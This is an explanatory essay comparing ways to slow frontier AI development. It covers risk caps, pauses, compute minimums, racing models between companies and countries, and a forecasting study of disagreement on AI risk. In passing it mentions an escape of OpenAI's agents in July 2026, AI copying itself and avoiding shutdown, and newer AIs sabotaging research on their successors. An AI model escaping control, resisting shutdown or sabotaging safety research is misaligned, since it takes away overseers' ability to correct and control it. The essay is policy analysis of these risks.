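Lifland and colleagues think the best option, if a government could run it well, is a cap on risk. Several outside assessors would each estimate the risk a company's work would create over the coming period. The government would average the estimates and require every company to stay below a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per month. A company could meet the limit without slowing down by choosing a less efficient but safer design or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved, whereas the compute minimums give it no incentive to do either.

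But a risk estimate is a judgment, so it is easier to manipulate than a count of chips. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. A government could use a harsh assessment to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove the assessor was biased. The limit is also very lenient by ordinary standards. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, while this limit would let each company take a one-in-a-hundred chance every month of something far worse.

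### Does 1% a month lead to 40%?

In an example Lifland and colleagues use to illustrate the cap, going from an AI that fully automates coding to one that dominates top human experts takes 18 months at full speed. The chance that AI irreversibly takes over is 75% at that speed and about 40% with the cap. With three frontier companies, they say, the capped figure means a takeover risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

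The chance of getting through 18 months with three companies at 1% each is 0.99 multiplied by itself 54 times, so the risk is

1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%.

That is close to 40%, but only if the dangerous period still lasts 18 months. The point of pacing is to make it last longer. If the companies used the extra year that Lifland and colleagues think the United States can afford, the period would be 30 months and the risk would be

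1 − 0.99^90 ≈ 60%.

To keep the total risk at 40% over 30 months, the cap would have to lower the average monthly risk per company from about 2.5% at full speed to about 0.57%. That is a cut of more than three quarters, instead of about three fifths.

Under any monthly cap, a company can comply every month and still build up a very large total risk by taking longer. To limit the total, a government would have to tighten the cap as development slowed, or also set a limit for the whole period.

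Lifland and colleagues say they are highly uncertain and give their figures "for the sake of example". The 40% doesn't come from a calculation, but the example still matters because Gan built an economic model on it.

### Two promises

A government that controls the pace of AI development might want to promise that the danger will never exceed a set monthly ceiling and that no capability level will arrive more than a year late, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when a government can keep both promises.

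In the model, a company at full speed gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and total computing power doubles every six months. Capability research speeds up with more computing power and with help from better AI models. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, and a month of it at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan chose that figure so that a year's pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, as in the AI Futures Project's example, and calls it the "fitted" productivity of safety research.

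More computing power speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, it would learn only about 2.7 times as fast as it does with 5%.

The ceiling in Gan's main scenario is about 1.6% per company per month, or 0.049 for three companies together. The required productivity follows in four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a monthly hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve that hazard about 5.8 times.
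2. With all computing power going to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the whole job takes about 17.2 months.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may run 12 months late, which gives 30 months.
4. If safety research were less productive than 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value, even 30 months wouldn't be enough.

If the figure is below 0.57, no schedule of pauses would let a government keep all of the promises, so it would have to allow either more danger or more delay. Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below 0.57.

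Even 0.57 is too optimistic, because it is based on the assumption that the company spends all 30 months on safety and builds its models with no computing power. Gan therefore looks for a policy that would work.

### Learn first, then build

Under Gan's policy, the company stops capability research for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. Then it develops the same models at the same pace, each 12 months later than originally planned. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can keep that pace by using one eighth of it for capability research instead of half, which leaves seven eighths for safety research.

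This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At exactly 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with nearly 90% at full speed in the same model. At the fitted productivity, the risk at full speed is 75%.

Gan finds that customers lose only 13% of the value of five years of AI services, even though they get nothing for 30 months. In the model, computing power grows about a thousandfold in five years, so most of the value comes near the end. But customers lose everything over the first two years, and the small five-year loss would not help a hospital that had come to rely on AI.

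A company with no customers would have no sales, so it's hard to see who would pay for its computing power to keep doubling. Gan assumes in the model that it doubles regardless of the rule. If the money ran out, the company would have to resume development with far fewer chips than planned, and both the delay and the loss to customers would grow.

Better evidence about how productive safety research is would greatly reduce the services customers lose under the policy. If the government knew that this productivity was at the fitted value, the company could learn for 7.5 months instead of 12, and customers would lose 4.1% of five-year services instead of 13%. The policy also depends on early safety research remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge became obsolete by then, the policy would need safety research to be more productive than the fitted value.

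### Early or late?

Lifland and colleagues would rather slow down late, when the danger is higher and smarter AIs can help with safety research. They criticise fixed compute minimums because most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak.

In Gan's model, slowing down early works best. If a company pauses for a year and moves its research computing power to safety, starting at once lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Knowledge gained early protects against all later risks, and waiting is fairly safe while the AI systems are weak. Late in the 18-month period, the systems are dangerous enough that pausing is also risky. After about month 16, an extra month's pause adds more danger than it removes.

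The best time to start a pause is later if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge becomes obsolete. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in month 9 and leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for a pause that starts immediately.

In that case, waiting gains only three points. The government would also have to recognise month 9 when it came. Three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months, so a government that planned a late pause but acted slowly could miss most of its chance. That seems a good reason to start early, even if Lifland and colleagues are right about the value of smarter AIs.

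The blogger felipecalerof warns in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that an early pause could freeze development when safety work isn't yet very effective, and that staying at a dangerous level gives thieves more time to steal a model. Gan's state hazard could in principle include theft, but Gan sets it to match the danger of losing control of AI.

### The rules on two axes

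The next table compares the rules using Gan's equations and the fitted productivity. Gan reports the results for full speed, the extra safety research, and the pause that moves research computing power to safety. The other probabilities, and the delays from the lag and the compute minimums, are calculated from the same equations.

| Rule | Longest delay | Probability of catastrophe | Computing power for customers |
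|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% | 45% |
| Extra safety research at customers' expense | None | 51% | Under 45% |
| Nine-month lag | 7.5 months | 73% | 45% |
| Compute minimums (70% and 25%) | 10 months | 19% | 70% |
| Year's pause, everything to customers | 12 months | 57% | 100% during the pause |
| Risk ceiling, companies at the limit | 12 months | 64% | 45% |
| Year's pause, research moved to safety | 12 months | 15% | 45% |
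| Learn first, then build | 12 months | 2% | None for 30 months |

The two pauses are equally long, but one leaves almost four times as much risk as the other. The remaining risk depends heavily on how companies use the computing power they no longer spend on capability research.

The compute minimums do well for the same reason: they multiply safety research by five. The delay is also shorter than one might expect from a rule that leaves only 5% for capability research. Lifland and colleagues assume that some safety research will improve capabilities anyway, as much as another 5% would. The effective share is then a tenth instead of a half. In Gan's model this cuts the speed of research at any given moment to √(0.1/0.5), or 45%, but growing computing power makes up some of the loss. The number of months T solves

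2^(T/12) − 1 = (2^(18/12) − 1) / 0.45,

which gives about 28 months instead of 18.

The nine-month lag barely reduces the risk, because companies keep spending only 5% on safety. Most of the extra time also comes late, when the models are already dangerous, so the added exposure almost cancels the benefit of the added knowledge. However, the 73% figure probably understates the lag's benefit, because one purpose of the rule is to keep the newest AIs from sabotaging research on their successors, and Gan's hazard doesn't fall when a company uses an older model. Lifland and colleagues also suggest combining the lag with a safety minimum, which would help a great deal.

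The risk ceiling leaves a 64% risk because it has the same problem as the 1% cap. At full speed, the hazard reaches the ceiling after about 13 months, when the cumulative hazard is roughly 0.20. If companies then stay at the limit for 17 months, they add another 0.83, bringing the total to 1.03, or a 64% risk. The risk would be much lower if assessors tightened the ceiling over time or companies stayed well below it.

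Extra safety research using computing power taken from customers does at least as well as four of the other rules, including full speed, on both delay and risk, and better on at least one. Customers might still prefer one of the others. A one-year pause with all computing power going to customers would more than double the amount available to them, but new models would arrive later.

### One group's judgments

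All these results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments about the 75%, the 18 months and the fall to 40%. Gan chose several other figures for illustration, such as the even split between state and step hazard.

The productivity of safety research matters most. If it were half the fitted value, the compute minimums would still cause a ten-month delay, but they would leave a risk of about 66% instead of 19%. Rules that fix how companies use computing power cause a predictable delay but leave the risk uncertain. Under a ceiling, the risk is predictable but the delay is not, because companies have to wait until the assessors are satisfied.

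The starting risk changes how worthwhile the delay is. The table applies the compute minimums to lower starting risks, keeping everything else the same.

| Risk at full speed | Risk with compute minimums | Points gained per month of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 19% | 5.5 |
| 25% | 4.4% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 0.8% | 0.4 |

The person who demands one point per month would support the minimums at a 25% starting risk but not at 10%. At 5%, even the person who demands half a point would oppose them. Someone who only wanted the delay to save more existing lives than it lost would support them in every row, and at any starting risk down to about 0.7%, even if advanced AI would prevent all deaths.

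### Who should give up the computing power?

The AI Futures Project's compute minimums take computing power from capability research and give some of it to customers. In the "extra safety research" row, the computing power comes from customers instead, and capability research continues as before. In a paper on safety compute, Gan compares the two sources by how much danger each removes per unit of service that customers lose.

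Taking computing power from customers leaves them with less now, while taking it from capability research makes them wait longer for better models and for the computing power that research will no longer need once development ends. Which option hurts customers less depends on how much of that freed computing power can serve them. If they would get more than about 64% of the company's computing power after development ends, it is better to take it from them now and finish on time. Otherwise, capability research should contribute too.

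According to its 2026 accounts, one leading AI company spent at least 73% of its computing budget on uses other than serving paying customers. At that share, Gan finds that taking computing power from capability research would sacrifice less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use everything the research freed. The case for taking it from research therefore looks stronger for this company than in Gan's baseline, where research uses only half of the computing power.

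In that baseline, adding cuts to capability research would lower the 51% risk by less than one more percentage point for the same loss to customers. The risk is much lower under the compute minimums, at 19%, because they involve ten months of delay and much more safety research.

### The case against

Mowshowitz, who supports preparing to pace AI, lists three objections to a pause: coordination is too hard, the benefits of AI are too great to give up, and AI won't become powerful enough to need one. The last two conflict, because AI that can soon cure most diseases will probably also be capable enough to be dangerous. If AI won't be that capable soon, a year's delay would give up little of the benefit.

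The objection about benefits is strongest for someone who thinks AI will be extremely useful and very safe. If the true risk were 0.5%, the compute minimums would reduce it by only about 0.4 percentage points, while ten months of preventable deaths would equal, in expected lives lost, a 0.6-point risk of extinction. At that level of risk, the opponents would be right, counting only people alive today.

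Some of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how fast AI will progress. Dean Ball, one of the letter's signatories, wants a temporary slowdown to a pace that would still be much faster than today's. Mowshowitz thinks opponents who want AI to go fast often picture a slower pace than the one the signatories want to avoid. If automated research never takes off, a rule that applies only once AI fully automates coding would have no effect, so those opponents would lose nothing.

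Another common objection is that China will take the lead. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies depend heavily on American models and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The one-year estimate, which could easily be wrong, limits how much any rule in the table can slow American companies before China catches up.

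The law may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no law allows this and that passing one would take too long. Lifland and colleagues concede that some of their options may need Congress to act. The June export controls show that the government can get a model withdrawn within three days, but the controls restricted who could use the model and didn't stop Anthropic from training the next one. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests a quicker route in which companies would coordinate delays through an industry group with a narrow antitrust exemption, modelled on a provision of the Defense Production Act.

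Congress shows little sign of acting quickly. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, although the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favourably to the September essay. Amodei also wants any federal law to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz supports both conditions. But they could lose the bill votes, because some lawmakers want a federal law mainly to replace state laws.

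Others distrust the companies calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. A leading company has an interest in rules that preserve its lead. That is a reason to have someone else write the rules, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

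Some critics think the proposals are far too weak. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei must believe good engineering and moderate caution will be enough, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to improve it. Geoffrey Irving, also quoted by Mowshowitz, says it is irrational for anyone to do capability research at a frontier company now. In his view, a company that stopped alone would make it easier for the others to stop. Mowshowitz wasn't yet convinced, but had become much less sure after learning more about the escape of OpenAI's agents.

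## How do rival companies and countries change the comparison?

When a rule slows one company for a year, the overall delay and the reduction in risk depend on what its rivals do. If they carry on, the most advanced AI may arrive just as soon as it would have without the rule and be almost as dangerous. If they slow down too, it will arrive later, but the risk may fall much further.

In this invented example, two equally advanced developers, A and B, each add 0.15 to the cumulative hazard when they race. A developer that spends an extra year on safety adds only 0.03. But if its rival doesn't do the same, customers and investors move to the rival, which expands and adds 0.24.

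| What they do | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe | A's chance of winning the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.30 | 26% | 50% |
| Only A slows | 0.27 | 24% | 10% |
| Both slow | 0.06 | 6% | 50% |

If A slows down alone, the risk falls by only two percentage points. The public loses very little, because B's models still arrive on time, but A gives up most of its chance of leading. If both slow down, the risk falls by 20 points and their relative chances of leading stay the same.

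Suppose winning the lead is worth 100 to either developer, A or B, while losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth zero. If B races, A can expect 37 from racing and 8 from slowing. If B slows, A can expect 69 from racing and 47 from slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. Neither slows down voluntarily, so each can expect 37, when both could have expected 47 by slowing.

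That calculation treats a catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. If a catastrophe is worth less than about −121 to A, A prefers to slow down as long as B does too. A would slow down alone only if the value were below about −1,300. Between those figures, each developer wants to do whatever the other does, so whether they slow down or race would depend on whether they trust each other.

### More competitors

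*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. If the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

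When there are more than a critical number of companies, they race to build AGI even though each expects it to leave them worse off. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every company loses 200, and otherwise the winner gains 100. A company with no rivals would expect 60 − 80 = −20, so it wouldn't build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a company expects to lose 80 by staying out and only 50 by joining the race with an even chance of winning. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that companies suffer the catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win.

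Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger depends on how many companies are racing. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer because each company can spend on both speed and safety. Above a critical number of companies, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. If only a few companies were racing, Jones's proposed tax on AI chips could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives.

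An extra competitor doesn't always make the race riskier. A government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers can improve welfare, though having fewer companies would reduce the ordinary competition that benefits customers.

### What a month is worth to a racing company

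Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the race. Each company chooses how much computing power to spend on capability research. Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have at stake. For N companies, each accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

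N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. The number κ measures how much a head start helps. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The prize is a fraction π = 1/2 of everything the companies have at stake.

The first term is N times the discount rate because each company counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second is what the company could gain by taking the prize from its rivals. With three companies, the terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, so each company requires a hazard reduction of about 0.083 for each month of delay. If the three acted together, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0025, because one of them would win the prize at any common speed. A racing company therefore requires 33 times as much hazard reduction per month of delay as the three would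 together.

| What the companies do | Months until the dangerous period ends | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three race | 18 | 75% |
| One almost stops research, two respond | About 20 for the two rivals | 57% |
| All three follow the best common rule | 69 | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most a year's delay | 30 | 47% |
| Only two companies exist, and both race | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five race | 15 | 81% |

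One company's restraint reduces the risk more here than in the two-developer example. Removing nearly all of its third of the hazard would by itself cut the risk from 75% to about 61%. The risk falls another four points because its rivals reduce their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The total reduction is still only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

The common rule's 69-month pace would maximise the companies' joint profits in the model, so it doesn't account for customers waiting for better AI. A voluntary promise to follow it wouldn't last, because each company would gain by speeding up again. The one-year version leaves a 47% risk partly because safety research stays at 5% of computing power. Gan's earlier model, which moved research computing power to safety during a year's pause, left a 15% risk.

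Racing can also undo some of the benefit of safety rules. If a government required every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety but didn't limit their speed, the companies would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 54%. The AI Futures Project's compute minimums left a 19% risk because they also limited capability research. Racing also reduces the benefit of better safety methods. In Gan's analysis, when safety research becomes more productive, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

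These figures depend heavily on κ, which Gan chose so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research. The figures show how strong the contest must be if companies behave that way, but they don't measure its actual strength. With a starting risk of 25%, a racing company would accept a month's delay for a hazard reduction of about 0.017, and the best common rule would lower the risk to about 4%.

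### Does a worse catastrophe slow the race?

One might expect companies to slow down if a catastrophe would be bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it makes no difference. In the simplest version, the first developer to deploy AGI pays I and wins V if it is safe, which has probability π. (In this model π is a probability of safety, not Gan's prize share.) The second wins nothing. If the AGI isn't safe, both suffer damage D. Their expected payoffs are

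first: πV − (1 − π)D − I,

second: −(1 − π)D.

The damage term is the same for going first and going second, so it cancels out when the two are compared. Going first is therefore better than going second whenever V is above I/π, but it has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose π is one half, deployment costs $10 billion and a catastrophe would do $1,000 billion of damage to each developer. The developers would rush to deploy an AGI worth more than $20 billion, even though they should expect to lose money unless it was worth more than $1,020 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the damage raises the upper limit to $2,020 billion but leaves the lower limit at $20 billion.

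The race gets worse if each developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. A developer that puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 40% would avoid $100 billion of expected damage by going first. It would deploy an AGI even if it made no profit from it, and the more it feared a catastrophe, the more reason it would have to hurry.

Sharing the prize can remove the reason to rush, but the shares have to be almost equal. Under Tan's formulas, the second developer in this example would need about 49.5% of the prize. Tan also proposes making developers pay for the harm they cause. This would give them a reason to weigh the danger when deciding whether to rush, because only the first developer would owe the money.

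D cancels only on the assumption that if one developer waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect peace. If waiting made a rival more likely to wait too, a developer that held back would face less expected damage, and D would no longer cancel.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time, and finds that greater danger slows them down. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only when the leading company's AI gets ahead of it. If both companies' profits grow by 10% a year when they race and 5% when they keep pace with safety knowledge, pacing is better for both once racing carries a hazard above 5% a year. At low hazards the companies race. At intermediate hazards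 either racing or pacing can be sustained, and at high hazards only pacing can.

Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest models, because a company can then build a larger lead before its rivals respond. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), analyzes companies that can't restart once they stop. If these companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they may race until a catastrophe is certain. But learning sooner can also make things worse when trust is only moderate, because each company may wait to see its rival stop first.

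| Model | What rivals do when one company holds back | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Deploy anyway | Waiting can't change the rival's decision |
| Gan | Slow somewhat or speed up, depending on the prize | Each company picks one speed and keeps to it |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Slow down if they believe the promise | A company can make a binding commitment |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Pause too, if the danger is high enough | Companies see each other's progress and can respond |

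In Gan's model of N competing companies, a small amount of restraint makes rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each company keeps whether or not it wins. Any prize is enough with two companies, but it has to be more than three times that amount with three companies and more than eight times with four. The response that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect may therefore be less likely in a market with many companies.

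Ordinary releases fit Fudenberg and Koh's model best, since companies can test a rival's new product within days and respond with their own. Tan's model would fit better if one company could secretly build an AI that gave it a permanent advantage. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased AI systems would make that secrecy harder to keep, so they would be useful even if they found no problems with the systems.

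### How far ahead is the United States?

The models also apply, more loosely, to countries. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States currently leads China by four to eight months, and they expect China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

Other estimates in months are similar. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on using American models' outputs for training.

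Comparisons of test scores make the race look much closer. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between US and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%.

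A small gap in scores can take months to close, and the measured gap depends on the tests used. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 topped a ranking of coding agents, but CAISI (2026) judged that its overall capabilities lagged behind the American frontier. Estimates of the gap in months are also uncertain. Epoch AI found that the best models anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months.

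The gap between Chinese and American models is hard to measure, partly because capabilities jump with each release. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can match a Chinese model with the American one just above or just below it, or compare smooth trends, and get a different gap each time. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. The best guess seems to be that the US leads by four to nine months in public models, but the evidence doesn't clearly show whether that lead is growing or shrinking.

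### Would slowing down hand over the lead?

The usual argument for developing AI quickly is that if the United States doesn't build advanced AI, somebody worse will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* attributes a version of this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the growth model in which faster technological progress can be safer.

Someone can accept that slowing down makes American AI safer and still oppose it because China might catch up. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% at full speed. A year's slowdown would lower it to 12% if the United States kept its lead, but raise it to 30% if China caught up and the two countries raced each other. The slowdown then reduces the overall risk only if the chance of losing the lead is below 8/18, or about 44%.

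Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and using American algorithms. If Chinese companies now take four to eight months to reach each American level, but would take a year without new American work to draw on, they would advance at one to two thirds of their present speed. A one-year American pause would therefore delay dangerous Chinese systems by about four to eight months.

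The risk of theft strengthens this argument. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China might obtain a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. Slowing capability research could leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous capability levels, provided companies quickly improved their security in the meantime.

The year could also be shorter than Lifland and colleagues think. Chinese companies might find new methods themselves once they had nothing to copy. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, China has dozens of strong developers compared with America's three frontier companies, so a setback at one or two Chinese developers might not hold the country back for long.

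Racing by the United States affects what China does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race, and that its advocates may overestimate what the winner would gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who can't accept being behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. If leaders in both countries thought this way, each would have good evidence that the other was racing, even if both would have preferred to slow down. The chance that China would respond to American restraint is a factual question, although how much a national lead should count depends partly on values.

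### What works without an agreement

Some policies reduce risk even if no other company or country adopts them, while others lose most of their effect.

| Policy | If rivals don't join | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of new diseases | Helps against attacks from anywhere | About the same |
| Better protection against theft | Helps preserve the lead | Less copying by countries outside the agreement |
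| Published safety research | Rivals can use it, but may race faster | Companies can keep the full gain in safety |
| One company slows down | Risk falls from 75% to 57% in Gan's model | Risk falls to 6% under the best common rule |
| The United States slows down | Buys about a year at most | Could buy years or even decades |

In Gan's model, if every company published its capability research at once, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace the best common rule would set. But foreign rivals could read the research too, so a publication policy that ended the race between American companies could shorten the American lead over China, unless Chinese companies also published their work.

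A national law can solve the problem of competition between American companies without China's help, since it binds all of them. But it can't keep AI below a dangerous level for longer than China takes to reach that level. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would be enough can therefore support a national slowdown on its own, while someone who thinks the research would take ten years needs an agreement with China.

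An agreement that lasts for years also creates a new danger, because countries could build up large stocks of chips that they aren't using for capability research. If the agreement broke down, AI could then advance very fast, so the AI Futures Project has proposed that each side be able to destroy the other's computing power if the agreement fails.

The United States could also start by limiting risk on its own. Lifland and colleagues suggest that it tighten its limit if China adopts similar rules and relax it if China speeds up. This would give China a reason to slow down, provided each country could see what the other was doing.

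## Which disagreements remain when the facts are agreed?

People can accept every figure in the table of six invented policies and still choose different policies. Suppose four people agree on the delays and the risks. They also agree that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that a successful AI would prevent all other deaths and raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. They put the chance that something else wipes out humanity at 0.1% for each year before that AI arrives.

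The four differ only in what they want.

- A **doctor** counts the lives of people alive today and nothing else.
- A **philosopher** also counts everyone who might live later, so humanity's survival matters far more than anything else.
- A **finance minister** puts near-term prosperity first and wants the highest expected income five years from now.
- A **lawyer** thinks nobody may expose another person to more than a 2% risk of being killed by AI.

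| Person | Choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Pause | Expected deaths are 10.7% of the population, against 15.2% with testing |
| Philosopher | Pause | Humanity's chance of survival is 89.9%, against 85.0% with testing |
| Finance minister | Pre-release testing | Expected income is 83.3% of what a safe launch today would bring, against 83.0% with the pause |
| Lawyer | None of the six | Even the pause leaves a 10% risk |

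The minister assumes that a catastrophe destroys all income and that three months of slower growth leave later income 2% lower. With testing, expected later income is therefore 0.85 × 0.98, or about 83.3%, of what it would be without a catastrophe or slower growth.

The doctor and the philosopher agree, although the doctor ignores future generations and the philosopher cares mostly about them. Their values would lead to different choices if the table included a ten-year pause that cut the risk to 6%. The philosopher would want the pause because it would raise humanity's chance of survival to 93%. The doctor would reject it because so many people would die while waiting that expected deaths would rise to about 14%.

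All four prefer testing to full speed. Even the minister prefers the year's pause to full speed, because a 20% chance of losing everything is bad for income too. A lawyer with a looser risk limit of 14% would choose the narrow licence, because it is the fastest policy that meets the limit. Nobody who trades risk against delay at a fixed rate would choose that licence.

### Changing one input at a time

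We can test whether a dispute is about facts or values by changing one input, keeping the rest fixed and seeing whether anyone's choice changes. In the next table, only the risk changes, falling by the same proportion for every policy.

| Person | 20% risk at full speed | 5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Pause | Pause | Testing |
| Philosopher | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| Finance minister | Testing | Full speed | Full speed |
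| Lawyer | None | None | Full speed |

The lawyer is the strictest of the four when the risk is 5% but one of the two most permissive when it is 2%, because a fixed limit gives no reason to reduce a risk that is already below it.

Now suppose the doctor believes the risk is 20% and argues for a pause, while the minister believes it is 2% and wants development to continue at full speed. The minister would choose testing if she accepted the doctor's 20%, or if she kept her own 2% but counted lives instead of income. Their dispute is partly about facts and partly about values, so evidence could bring them closer but couldn't make them agree.

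Real arguments often mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Someone might agree with the editorial because they think extinction is very unlikely, or because they think present harms have a stronger moral claim. A good way to tell is to ask whether they would still agree if the risk of extinction were 20%.

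### Eight weeks of discussion

An experiment from 2023 suggests that people can still disagree about facts, not just values, after long discussion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which is a factual question. They defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

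The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were all subject experts, recruited through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median time spent on the project was 80 hours for sceptics and 31 hours for concerned participants.

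| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The groups hardly converged, and the sceptics had little to do with the concerned group's drop from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

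Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether the testing organisation METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7 to 21.5.

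The groups started with different beliefs about how to predict the future. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants pointed out that a newly arrived, more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. One group may be right, but it could take decades to find out which.

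Forecasters' records don't yet help much in deciding whose beliefs about long-term risk to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* looked at 38 questions from 2022 that now have answers. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the AI progress that happened on four benchmarks, while subject experts had given it 24.6%. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

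The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is close to what they had in mind, so the disagreement may be smaller now.

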